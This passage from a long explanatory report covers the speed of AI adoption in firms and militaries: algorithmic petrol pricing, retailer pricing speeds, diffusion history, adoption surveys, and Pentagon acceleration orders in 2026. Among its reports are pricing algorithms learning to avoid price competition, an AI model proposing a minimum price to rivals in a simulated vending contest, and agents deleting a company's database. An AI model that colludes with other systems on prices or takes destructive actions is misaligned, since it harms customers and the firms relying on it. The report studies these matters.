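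Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by about 15% at stations with competitors nearby but did not raise them at stations without competitors. This suggests that the software changed how stations competed and did not just help them predict demand. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. The announcement of a later talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30%.

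The adoption delay seems to have been short here. Many stations changed their behaviour in the season the software came on the market, perhaps because head offices handled much of the adoption. Vendors said that a large majority of customers let the software run without human intervention, so the approval delay had nearly gone. Even so, margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, according to the working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers think the programs spent that year learning that undercutting doesn't pay. Where both stations had adopted, each became more likely to respond to a price cut immediately with its own, so the first to cut gained few customers before the other followed.

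So the systems in a contest can act within minutes and still take a year to produce a result, for reasons unrelated to procurement or approval. That year could have given a regulator time to act, but no regulator had a list of adopters. The working paper appeared more than three years after the software spread, even though the market had unusually complete public data. Newer systems may not need a year to learn. The petrol programs probably learned by trial and error, whereas in the simulated vending contest GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors.

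The outcome was also closer to collusion than to conflict. Faster responses to price cuts made price wars pointless, so drivers paid more. The working paper gives little evidence that adopting first helps a station, since average margins across the market didn't change where only one of two stations had adopted. But that average could hide a gain for one station and a loss for the other.

### Retailers at different speeds

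Lasting differences in speed are easier to see in online shopping. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two could change a price within the hour. One changed prices once a day, in the early morning, and the other two only once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

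The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the two fastest changed their own prices for it 13% and 34% more often over the next three days than they otherwise would have. The fast retailers also charged less. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. Five firms are a small sample, and two of them were pharmacy chains, which may charge more for other reasons.

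Brown and MacKay's model offers an explanation. A slow retailer knows that any price it sets on Sunday will stand for a week while a faster competitor undercuts it. A low price would win it few customers, so it sets a high one. The fast retailer then has to charge only slightly less. Both charge more than they would if they set prices at the same moment, and the fast one earns more. Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to their data, and it implied that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%.

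The slow retailers were using software too, so waiting for a manager's approval does not explain this gap. Brown and MacKay think part of the cause was organisational. Even with the same hardware and software as their faster rivals, the slow firms would probably need "significant organizational changes" to keep up, because frequent price changes can disrupt marketing plans and stock management. This supports the view that organisations slow AI down, but some firms were slowed more than others, and in the model the faster firm profited from the difference.

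The slow firms may not want to catch up. In the model, if one firm matches the other's speed, they compete harder on price again, so each does better by being either faster or slower than the other. If this holds more widely, hosts will not always race to drop their delays. But the result depends on both firms gaining from higher prices, and two armies or two bidders for the same oven maker have no such shared gain.

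A slower firm can also fare much worse than this. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), a later theoretical paper, shows how a fast firm that commits to a lasting pricing rule can force a slower one to keep its prices high. The fast firm can earn more than it would in a cartel. In the paper's simulations, a slower firm that learned by experience soon gave in.

### A delay imposed on everyone

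A government can slow down competing petrol stations, which no single station can do. Since 1 April 2026, Germany has allowed stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can still cut them at any time. Before that, stations changed prices more than 20 times a day, and prices rose and fell in seven or eight daily cycles. The rule reduced these to one cycle, which drivers can follow.

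*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after it. Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while those on diesel showed no clear change. The increase was largest at first and then faded. The result is tentative because the rule covered every station, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and took effect during an energy crisis caused by the war in Iran. But there are plausible reasons for it. Predictable prices may make it easier for stations to coordinate without talking to each other. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon also can't raise it again until noon the next day, which makes cutting riskier.

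ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reports that by September drivers knew the best time to fill up, but prices had not fallen as hoped. By then, the question of abolishing the rule had reached the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states.

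## How slowly do firms adopt AI, compared with earlier technologies?

Many German petrol stations changed their pricing within a few months of new pricing software becoming available. The software did one narrow job, and a head office could buy it for a whole chain. AI is more like a *general-purpose technology*, one used across most of the economy, such as electricity or computing. Firms took decades to benefit much from those technologies, mainly because they had to reorganise first.

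### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity began to benefit soon afterwards. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, many owners who installed electricity found that it saved them little.

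In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners placed machines where the shafts could reach them, often over several floors. Many early buyers of electric motors replaced the engine with one or a few large motors and kept the shafts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. The change meant rebuilding the factory and retraining its workers, so an owner whose old building was still sound had good reason to wait.

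Alder could treat AI in the same way. Its system might draft a weekly price list that a clerk retypes into the old software, which would save the clerk about an hour. To gain more, Alder would have to redesign how it buys and prices its goods. But the forty years David measured was the time an entire industry took to become more productive. It is a poor estimate of how long Birch is safe, because Alder can sign an exclusive contract with an oven maker without rebuilding anything.

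### How long technologies took to reach countries

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied a much wider range of cases in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, but many recorded how much they used it later, such as how many telephones they had. Comin and Hobijn inferred the starting date from how that use grew. Use rises steeply at first and then levels off, so a country where it is still rising steeply probably started recently. If a country started early but uses little of the technology, its use is low but already levelling off.

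On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to less than twenty years for personal computers and the internet, and was generally shorter for newer technologies.

AI is very fast by this measure, since people in most countries could use a chatbot within months of its release. But the measure covers only a technology's arrival in a country, which is the start of the process David described. Technologies could arrive ever sooner while firms reorganise as slowly as they did in 1910.

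### Costs first, gains later

Reorganisation also makes a technology look less useful than it is at first, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose Alder's ten employees produce £1 million of output a year. Two of them then spend a year cleaning up stock records and writing procedures for an AI system. Output falls to £800,000 for the same ten salaries, so measured productivity drops by 20%. The tidy records and new procedures are valuable, but Alder's accounts don't list them as an asset. The next year all ten employees return to their usual work and produce £1.2 million with the system's help. Measured productivity rises by 50%, which exaggerates the improvement because the accounts left out the earlier investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

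Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the missing investment. Investors value a firm's computers at far more than they cost, presumably because the firm also owns the procedures and skills that make them useful. When the researchers counted these assets for computer hardware and software, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

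The J-curve makes early evidence hard to interpret. If AI has not raised a firm's productivity, the firm may be investing for later, or AI may not be much use to it. The worry for conflict is that a firm could spend the flat part of the curve building connections that let its AI system act, without outsiders seeing any sign of this in the productivity figures.

### The S-shaped curve

The spread of a technology usually follows an S-shape, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, proposed a simple equation for it in 1969:

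dF/dt = (*p* + *q*F)(1 − F).

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, dF/dt is how fast that share is growing, and 1 − F is the share still to adopt. The coefficient *p* is the rate at which those remaining would adopt without any example from others, for instance after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient *q* measures how much the example of earlier adopters adds to that rate. At the start, when F is zero, only *p* affects growth, but later *q* usually has the larger effect.

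With invented values of *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4 a year, and then with *q* doubled, the equation gives these times.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.4 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 12.5 |
| *q* = 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

Doubling *q* nearly halves the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90%, but shortens the time to reach 10% by less than a year. Slow growth in the early years is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay slow.

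Rivalry raises *q* if adopters take customers from firms that wait. Once a few wholesalers reprice their ovens every hour, the rest lose sales every week until they do the same. But rivalry can also lower *q*. If Alder has already signed up the only oven maker, Birch has less to gain from a system that negotiates with oven makers. The slower online retailers in Brown and MacKay's model also had a reason not to catch up, because matching a rival's speed would have lowered prices. Firms also copy each other simply because they have seen something work, so a high *q* doesn't prove rivalry.

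### How many firms use AI

The most useful regular survey is the US Census Bureau's, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. By late 2025, the figure was about 10% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover AI in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18% even though firms had not suddenly changed what they were doing.

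Under the broader question, use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a table in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau then had to change the wording again because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many respondents.

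If every firm eventually adopts AI, the Bass equation with *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4 would produce about this much growth, roughly eight percentage points a year. Using *p* = 0.06 and *q* = 0.2 would fit about as well. But adoption would take about seven and a half years to rise from 25% to 90% with the first pair of values, and nearly eleven with the second. A year of data isn't enough to tell which pair is closer, or whether every firm will eventually adopt AI.

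Large firms are well ahead of small ones in adopting AI. Averaged over six surveys to October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a supplement to the same survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, 50% to 60% already used AI. The firms with the most power to harm a competitor are therefore adopting AI earlier than the overall adoption rate suggests.

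Firms have also become better at predicting their own use. In late 2023 they expected adoption to grow much faster than it did. In late 2025 slightly more than 20% expected to use AI within six months and about 21% did, according to an American government study described by TechInformed. In the spring of 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October the actual figure was a little higher. Regulators could use these forecasts as a few months' warning of a rise in adoption, though not of what any particular firm will do with AI.

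Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark but only 5.2% in Romania, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that use among firms with at least ten employees rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026.

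Some other estimates are much higher. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of all businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. But that figure covers only businesses in the payment data of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The investor Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that a payment doesn't prove that anyone uses the product, and that payment records miss free tools.

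By most of these counts, AI is spreading faster than electric motors did. Motors took about twenty years to go from 5% to half of factory power. AI went from under 4% of American firms to 25% in three years, although part of the rise came from the broader survey question. The comparison overstates AI's lead, because a firm counts as a user if one employee asked a chatbot for a slogan last week, whereas the figure for motors measured how much power they could supply. The Knight essay raises a similar doubt about the comparison with personal computers. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market release, and personal computers reached 20% within three, but a computer cost far more to try.

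### From having AI to letting it act

Having access to AI is very different from using it. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor report that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after the first ones came out. They think adoption feels faster than it is because new AI features reach everyone at once, so people have to decide immediately whether to use each one, even if they usually decide against it.

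Regular use is often light. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In Britain, only 10% of firms using AI told the ONS they used it extensively. In the American supplement, 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

Effects on jobs and output have been correspondingly small. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years, though they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of firms in the Census survey reported no effect on their number of employees over six months, and the rest were about evenly split between increases and decreases.

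These are managers' impressions, but pay records from the early years are consistent with them. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on either, and could rule out average changes larger than about 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were in wide use, so the study provides little evidence about firms that use agents now.

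Gibson (2026), in *Chief procurement officers stalling on required AI role redesign*, reports that 63% of senior procurement leaders expected AI to improve their department's performance significantly within three years, but only 25% had redesigned jobs because of it. The figures come from two surveys by the consultancy Gartner, one of 213 procurement leaders and the other of 1,303 executives, of whom 134 worked in procurement.

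Small samples can't explain the gap between 63% and 25%. The respondents probably weren't a random sample, but if they were, the 25% would have a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. Gartner also sells advice on this kind of change, and "significantly improve" can mean almost anything. The survey of 213 covered only organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it is weak evidence about wholesalers the size of Alder.

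*Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 18% of the organisations in the same Gartner survey had fully defined when AI could act alone and when a person had to approve. This was the lowest figure among the seven changes Gartner asked about. It could mean that most organisations have not let AI act alone, in which case slow adoption is limiting conflict, or that some already let AI act without clear rules.

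Agents are still uncommon outside a few departments. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, 12% said their organisations were scaling up agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. A firm can use an agent and still approve everything the agent does, so the share of firms that let agents act without approval is probably smaller.

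### Why adoption takes time

Many firms that don't use AI face no particular obstacle. In June 2026, 41% of British firms with at least ten employees told the ONS that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI. In an earlier British government survey, reported by the consultancy Technopolis Group, the leading barriers were not seeing a need for AI and lacking the skills to use it. A firm that sees no need for AI may change its mind once a competitor starts using it to win customers. This kind of delay could therefore end quickly, but delays inside firms that already want AI are harder to overcome.

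*Data access* is often the first obstacle. An AI system that sets prices needs sales records, supplier contracts and stock levels, and firms may not want to send these to an AI company. In areas such as health care, the law may forbid it. Even when everyone agrees to share, the data may not fit together. HBS AI Institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing* describes a professional-services firm operating in more than 170 countries, where what was supposed to be a single process existed in dozens of versions. Engineers can't connect an AI system to such a process until somebody decides which version to keep.

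*Security review* takes time because reviewers have to work out what the system can reach, whether an outsider could trick it, and where the data goes. A tool that can sign contracts needs closer review than one that only drafts text, so review tends to take longest for the systems that could do the most damage. Firms can avoid much of this review by using AI only for advice. The ONS found that free software was the most common way of adopting AI in wholesale and retail. An employee at Alder could therefore ask a free chatbot how to drive Birch out of the oven market long before the purchasing department had approved anything, but a person would still have to carry out the plan.

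*Liability* slows adoption when firms would have to pay for the system's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of medicine, where most doctors in an American survey used AI, but often for tasks like writing up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who follows bad advice may face a malpractice claim, and professional codes and rules on medical devices also restrain use. By contrast, a wholesaler that takes a rival's supplier usually faces no claim, unless it breaks competition law.

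*Unwritten knowledge* causes delay because experienced staff know things that aren't in any file. A buyer at Alder may know that one supplier always delivers late in August, or that another will accept a lower price if Alder pays within a week. Gartner advises firms to write down how their best buyers make decisions before expanding the use of agents. This takes time, and the buyers may be reluctant to help, since they are hard to replace partly because of what they know.

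*Job redesign* is the modern counterpart of rebuilding the factory. A firm has to decide who checks the system's work, who may overrule it, and what happens to people whose tasks it takes over. The Harvard article recommends asking whether a process would exist at all if the firm started again today. This is sensible but hard to do while the firm still relies on the old process to fill orders. The article summarises work by two Harvard researchers and a Microsoft marketing executive, so some of the advice comes from a company that sells AI to such firms.

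### Could AI do the integration work?

AI can now do some of the work of installing AI. It can convert records, link systems, compare versions of a process, draft security documents, and interview staff and turn their answers into written rules. AI companies already provide people for this work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention OpenAI's engineers, who have helped the tractor maker John Deere and farmers use AI. If AI could do more of this work, smaller firms might get help that only large customers can expect today.

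The time AI saves depends on how much of the delay consists of such work. In the earlier example, Alder needed six months for procurement, three for authorisation and nine for integration. Suppose six of the nine integration months are spent writing software and converting records, and AI does this eight times as fast. Those six months shrink to about three weeks, and the total falls from eighteen months to just under thirteen. Even if AI did this work instantly, Alder would still need twelve months.

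Most of the remaining time goes to decisions that people still have to make. The security officer, for instance, has to decide whether documents written by one AI system are good enough grounds for trusting a similar one. So AI probably saves the most time on data work, some on gathering unwritten knowledge and reviewing security, and almost none on redesigning jobs and settling liability.

Managers could shorten these decisions too, by caring less about getting them right. A firm losing customers to a faster competitor might approve in a week what it used to discuss for three months. AI would contribute indirectly, because managers can no longer say the decision has to wait until the engineers finish.

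### Software as the hardest case

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where regulation was not an obstacle. Software development is the best place to test this, because regulation is light, AI is very good at the work, and programmers can integrate the tools themselves.

Software developers adopted AI very quickly. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the writer Newport informally surveyed more than 300 developers and found that most had moved from writing code to instructing agents, though enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in June 2026 in Narayanan and Kapoor's own newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, also calls adoption in the profession "exceptionally rapid".

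The newsletter argues that people still control the important parts of the job. It divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. AI has taken over much of the building. A study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub found that agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. The newsletter concludes that deciding and checking now determine how fast software gets released. It also cites Federal Reserve economists, who found that the number of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

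The GitHub figures could also mean that developers are checking code less closely. If the same fraction of the code reached users as before, each release would contain about six times as much of it, and developers would be giving each line less attention unless they spent six times as long checking each release. Some of the extra code never reaches users, as another study cited by the newsletter found that developers kept only 44% of the code their agents produced. But the same study found that when people let the agent work without reviewing its code, that code introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers had volunteered to be recorded, so they may not be typical.

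Whether this counts against the 2025 observation depends on what "consequential" covers. Much code runs games and internal tools, where a mistake is merely annoying. But programmers also write the software for banks, hospitals and power companies, and at least some of that work is consequential, so programming is a fair example of rapid adoption in a task that matters. The observation is more accurate as a claim about who makes the final decision, since most professional teams apparently still review what they release and take responsibility for it. According to the newsletter, stories of agents deleting a company's database make the news because they are unusual, but nobody has good data on how often firms supervise AI poorly in high-stakes work.

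The case also suggests why adoption has been slower in other work. Programmers keep their work in files that a computer can read and test, and they can connect a new tool with little help. If AI makes purchasing records as tidy as code and connects itself to them, buyers might adopt agents almost as quickly as programmers did. But a buyer may not learn that an exclusive contract was a bad idea until a year after signing it, whereas programmers can often test a program before releasing it.

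### What adoption figures miss about rivalry

Surveys measure the share of firms that use AI, but conflict between AI systems also depends on whether those firms' rivals use it. If 25% of firms use AI and rivals adopt it independently of each other, both firms use it in about 6% of rival pairs and exactly one does in 38%. If rivals always copy each other, both use it in 25% of pairs and there are no pairs where only one does. A survey figure of 25% is consistent with both cases, although a contest in which only one firm uses AI is very different from one in which both do. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 41% use AI, so if rivals adopted it independently, both would use it in 17% of pairs and exactly one would in 48%.

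The surveys also record little about what the systems are allowed to do. The October 2026 version of the Census question lists marketing, customer service and pricing as examples of use, and a firm answers yes if any of them applies. A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements therefore counts the same as one that lets an agent change every price overnight. None of the surveys measures the delegated share or whether a system's actions affect a competitor.

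Firms may not know how much their employees use AI. In Britain, 55% of employees used AI for work or education in mid-2026, while 35% of firms reported using it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs at the end of 2025, compared with about 18% of firms. Some of the gap arises because large firms employ so many people, but some employees also use AI that their employer hasn't bought or approved. Larger British firms were especially likely to tell the ONS that they weren't sure how many of their staff used AI.

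## How quickly do states and armed forces take up AI?

Armed forces face less everyday pressure to change than firms do. A wholesaler that adopts AI too slowly notices that it is losing customers, but an armed force may not find out that it has fallen behind until it fights a war, and the legislature keeps funding it in the meantime. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that this is partly why armed forces tend to be conservative. But a government that believes its rival is getting ahead can order its forces to adopt AI faster, as the US government did in 2026.

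### Money, organisation and skills

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that two things determine who takes up a military innovation. The first is its *financial intensity*, or how much it costs, which depends on its unit price and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The second is how much a force has to reorganise to use it, for example by retraining officers or changing whom it promotes. *Adoption capacity* is the money and organisational flexibility a force needs to meet both requirements.

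Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change. Britain built the first ones during the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies worked out how to organise a fleet around them. Few other navies managed it. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, cost almost nothing but required armed groups to give up their established methods. Newer groups took it up more readily than older ones such as the Provisional IRA.

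The theory implies that lack of money should keep few countries from adopting AI, because private companies have already paid to develop commercial models and renting one is cheap by military standards. Reorganisation is harder, because an army keeps its knowledge of targets, supplies and terrain in separate systems, run by people with separate careers. If reorganisation is the main obstacle, flexible forces will gain the most from AI, and they may not be the richest. Scharre mentions that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. But people still steer most of Ukraine's drones, so this is better evidence about cheap weapons than about AI.

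Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, studies whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that spreads general-purpose technologies most widely gains most from them, whoever invented them, and that this matters more to a country's rise than the common explanation, which is dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others catch up. Germany led in much of the chemical industry before the First World War, but the United States pulled ahead economically because its ordinary factories took up machine tools and interchangeable parts and its colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because Japan led in several branches of electronics, but American firms spread computing across more of the economy.

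The process Ding describes takes decades, so it is a poor guide to who would win a war next year. But governments may conclude from it that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. A government that wants power would then have to shorten the adoption delay in its own agencies and armed forces, the same delay that is supposed to keep conflict slow.

### An adoption competition

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race, at least by the usual academic definition, although journalists and officials often say they are. That definition requires two countries to raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Defence budgets have historically grown by 4% or 5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10% in arms races. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion for AI research in the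 Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7% of the total.

Scharre told Rodriguez that the two countries were in an "adoption competition" instead. He thought American laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the US military was at least five years behind the frontier in using AI, and perhaps ten. A one-year lead matters little to a military that far behind. In a hypothetical case, if American laboratories led by a year, but the US military took six years to adopt a model and China's took four, American units would be using six-year-old American frontier models. Chinese units would be using four-year-old Chinese frontier models, which would be as good as five-year-old American ones. China's forces would be a year ahead despite its weaker laboratories.

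Scharre didn't claim to know which country adopts AI faster, and any single figure for the whole US military will be rough. But the reasoning gives each government a strong motive to shorten its own delay, because adopting AI a year sooner is worth as much as gaining a year in research and may be easier.

This competition can do harm even if countries spend little on it. If one country fields systems faster because it fears another, the other has a reason to do the same, and both may cut their testing. The US military has cut tests to meet a schedule before. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which suggests that pressure to cut tests can arise without a foreign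 rival.

### The ordinary American path

The American military usually has to budget for a new system before buying it. The services begin drafting their requests about two years before they can spend the money, because the president's staff must combine the requests and Congress must vote on them. An office that discovers a useful AI product in January may have no money of its own for it until the autumn of the following year. If Congress is late, as it often is, the temporary laws that keep the government running generally forbid new programmes.

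Contracting officers then write down what they need, compare bids and sign a contract, and testers check whether the product works in realistic conditions. Before the product can run on a military network, an official must grant it an *authority to operate*, which means accepting responsibility for the security risk. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) found that this step alone routinely takes three to six months or longer in the army, navy and air force. In the last stage, fielding, units connect the system to their own data and learn to use it.

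Armed forces spend some of this time repeating work. According to Courtney, an AI system approved for the army's office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field. If the air force certified a program that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the navy would test it from scratch before using it on ships' turbines, and would not even have to read the air force's results.

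The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in June 2025 that major weapons programmes that had not yet delivered anything expected to take almost twelve years on average from their start to a first usable capability. That figure covers equipment such as aircraft and warships, and shouldn't be applied to a chatbot. But the army tends to buy AI as a component of a particular vehicle or aircraft, and a targeting aid built for a new vehicle may not enter service until the vehicle does. The same model could therefore take a few months to reach a headquarters and a decade to reach a tank.

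GAO also found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and Courtney thinks the resulting gaps remained in 2026. Without guidance, adoption can be slow because each service repeats the others' tests, and careless because a contracting officer who has never bought AI may forget to ask for the information that testers need to check the system.

### Orders to hurry

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to remove much of this delay. In a strategy memorandum, he told the AI office of the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, to get the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Suppliers' ability to keep to that schedule would be a primary criterion for choosing between them. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet every month and could waive any requirement not set by law. Officials who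 refused the AI office's requests for data would have seven days to justify the refusal, and military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would have their funding reviewed.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, so he may have meant AI that does what its users intend, or just agreement among the department's offices. Either way, he was willing to accept some mistakes to move faster. He also wanted obstacles removed in areas including testing and certification.

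These orders address every part of the adoption delay. The supplier rule shortens procurement, the board shortens authorisation, and the data rule shortens integration. None of them requires commanders to stop approving individual actions, although one project would use AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

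Hegseth also wanted contracts to permit any lawful use of a supplier's models. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In May, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. An office can now change models without looking for a new vendor, so later purchases should be quicker. But network access is only the first step in integration, and the agreements alone don't show what units do with the models.

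President Donald Trump extended the effort on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to rewrite their purchasing procedures, so that their staff would no longer have older models than the public. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. That describes the emphasis fairly, but Trump also ordered rigorous testing and gave the agencies the same 120 days to draft standard methods for it. He also required that no company be able to change a system materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes the 30-day target harder to meet, because somebody has to look at each new model before approving it.

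### The rules on autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Horowitz, who by then worked at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that a weapon covered by the policy needs one senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need.

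It is unclear how much these reviews slow adoption. As of March 2019, no weapon had been through one, because none had needed to. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons were under review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The requirement may have discouraged developers from proposing such weapons, or developers may have had none ready.

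The policy also does not cover software that recommends targets but leaves the firing to people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, the reviews would cover far more of the AI it uses.

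Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump's order, worried that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies, particularly if it shortened testing or left commanders less able to use their own judgement. Congress has some power to prevent this, since the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported on a bill that would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, and a Senate committee put provisions on AI and autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The defence act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and to have a framework for doing so by June 2027, nearly a year after the first demonstrations that Hegseth demanded.

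### What had arrived by December 2026

The clearest result of the effort to move faster was a set of procedures for staff who write software with the help of AI. The Pentagon's chief information officer signed them on 31 August, and they took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

The 30-day target is harder to check. Courtney concluded in April that existing procedures could not meet it, because getting an authority to operate took much longer. The Pentagon may be able to avoid this delay for office work. Its GenAI.mil service offers commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff, and officials can authorise the service as a whole instead of each model on it. New models then need no separate approval, just as they would need none at Alder if its security officer approved "the pricing assistant"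 rather than a particular model. The project's leaders report their progress to the deputy secretary every month, but not to the public, so outsiders can't tell how often the department meets the target.

The new version of Directive 3000.09 was due on 3 September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discussed what it should contain. By early December, the Pentagon appeared to have published neither a new version nor an explanation for the delay. It may have finished one without announcing it, but as far as the public knows, the 2023 rules still apply.

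Hegseth also saw the existing organisation as part of the problem, and on 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Two months later its planners set a timetable, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They intend to choose a commander by 7 January and to have a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027. A new command needs a law from Congress, though the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass one. Horowitz's theory suggests that such reorganisation matters more than buying drones, but it will take at least a year, even with Hegseth's full support.

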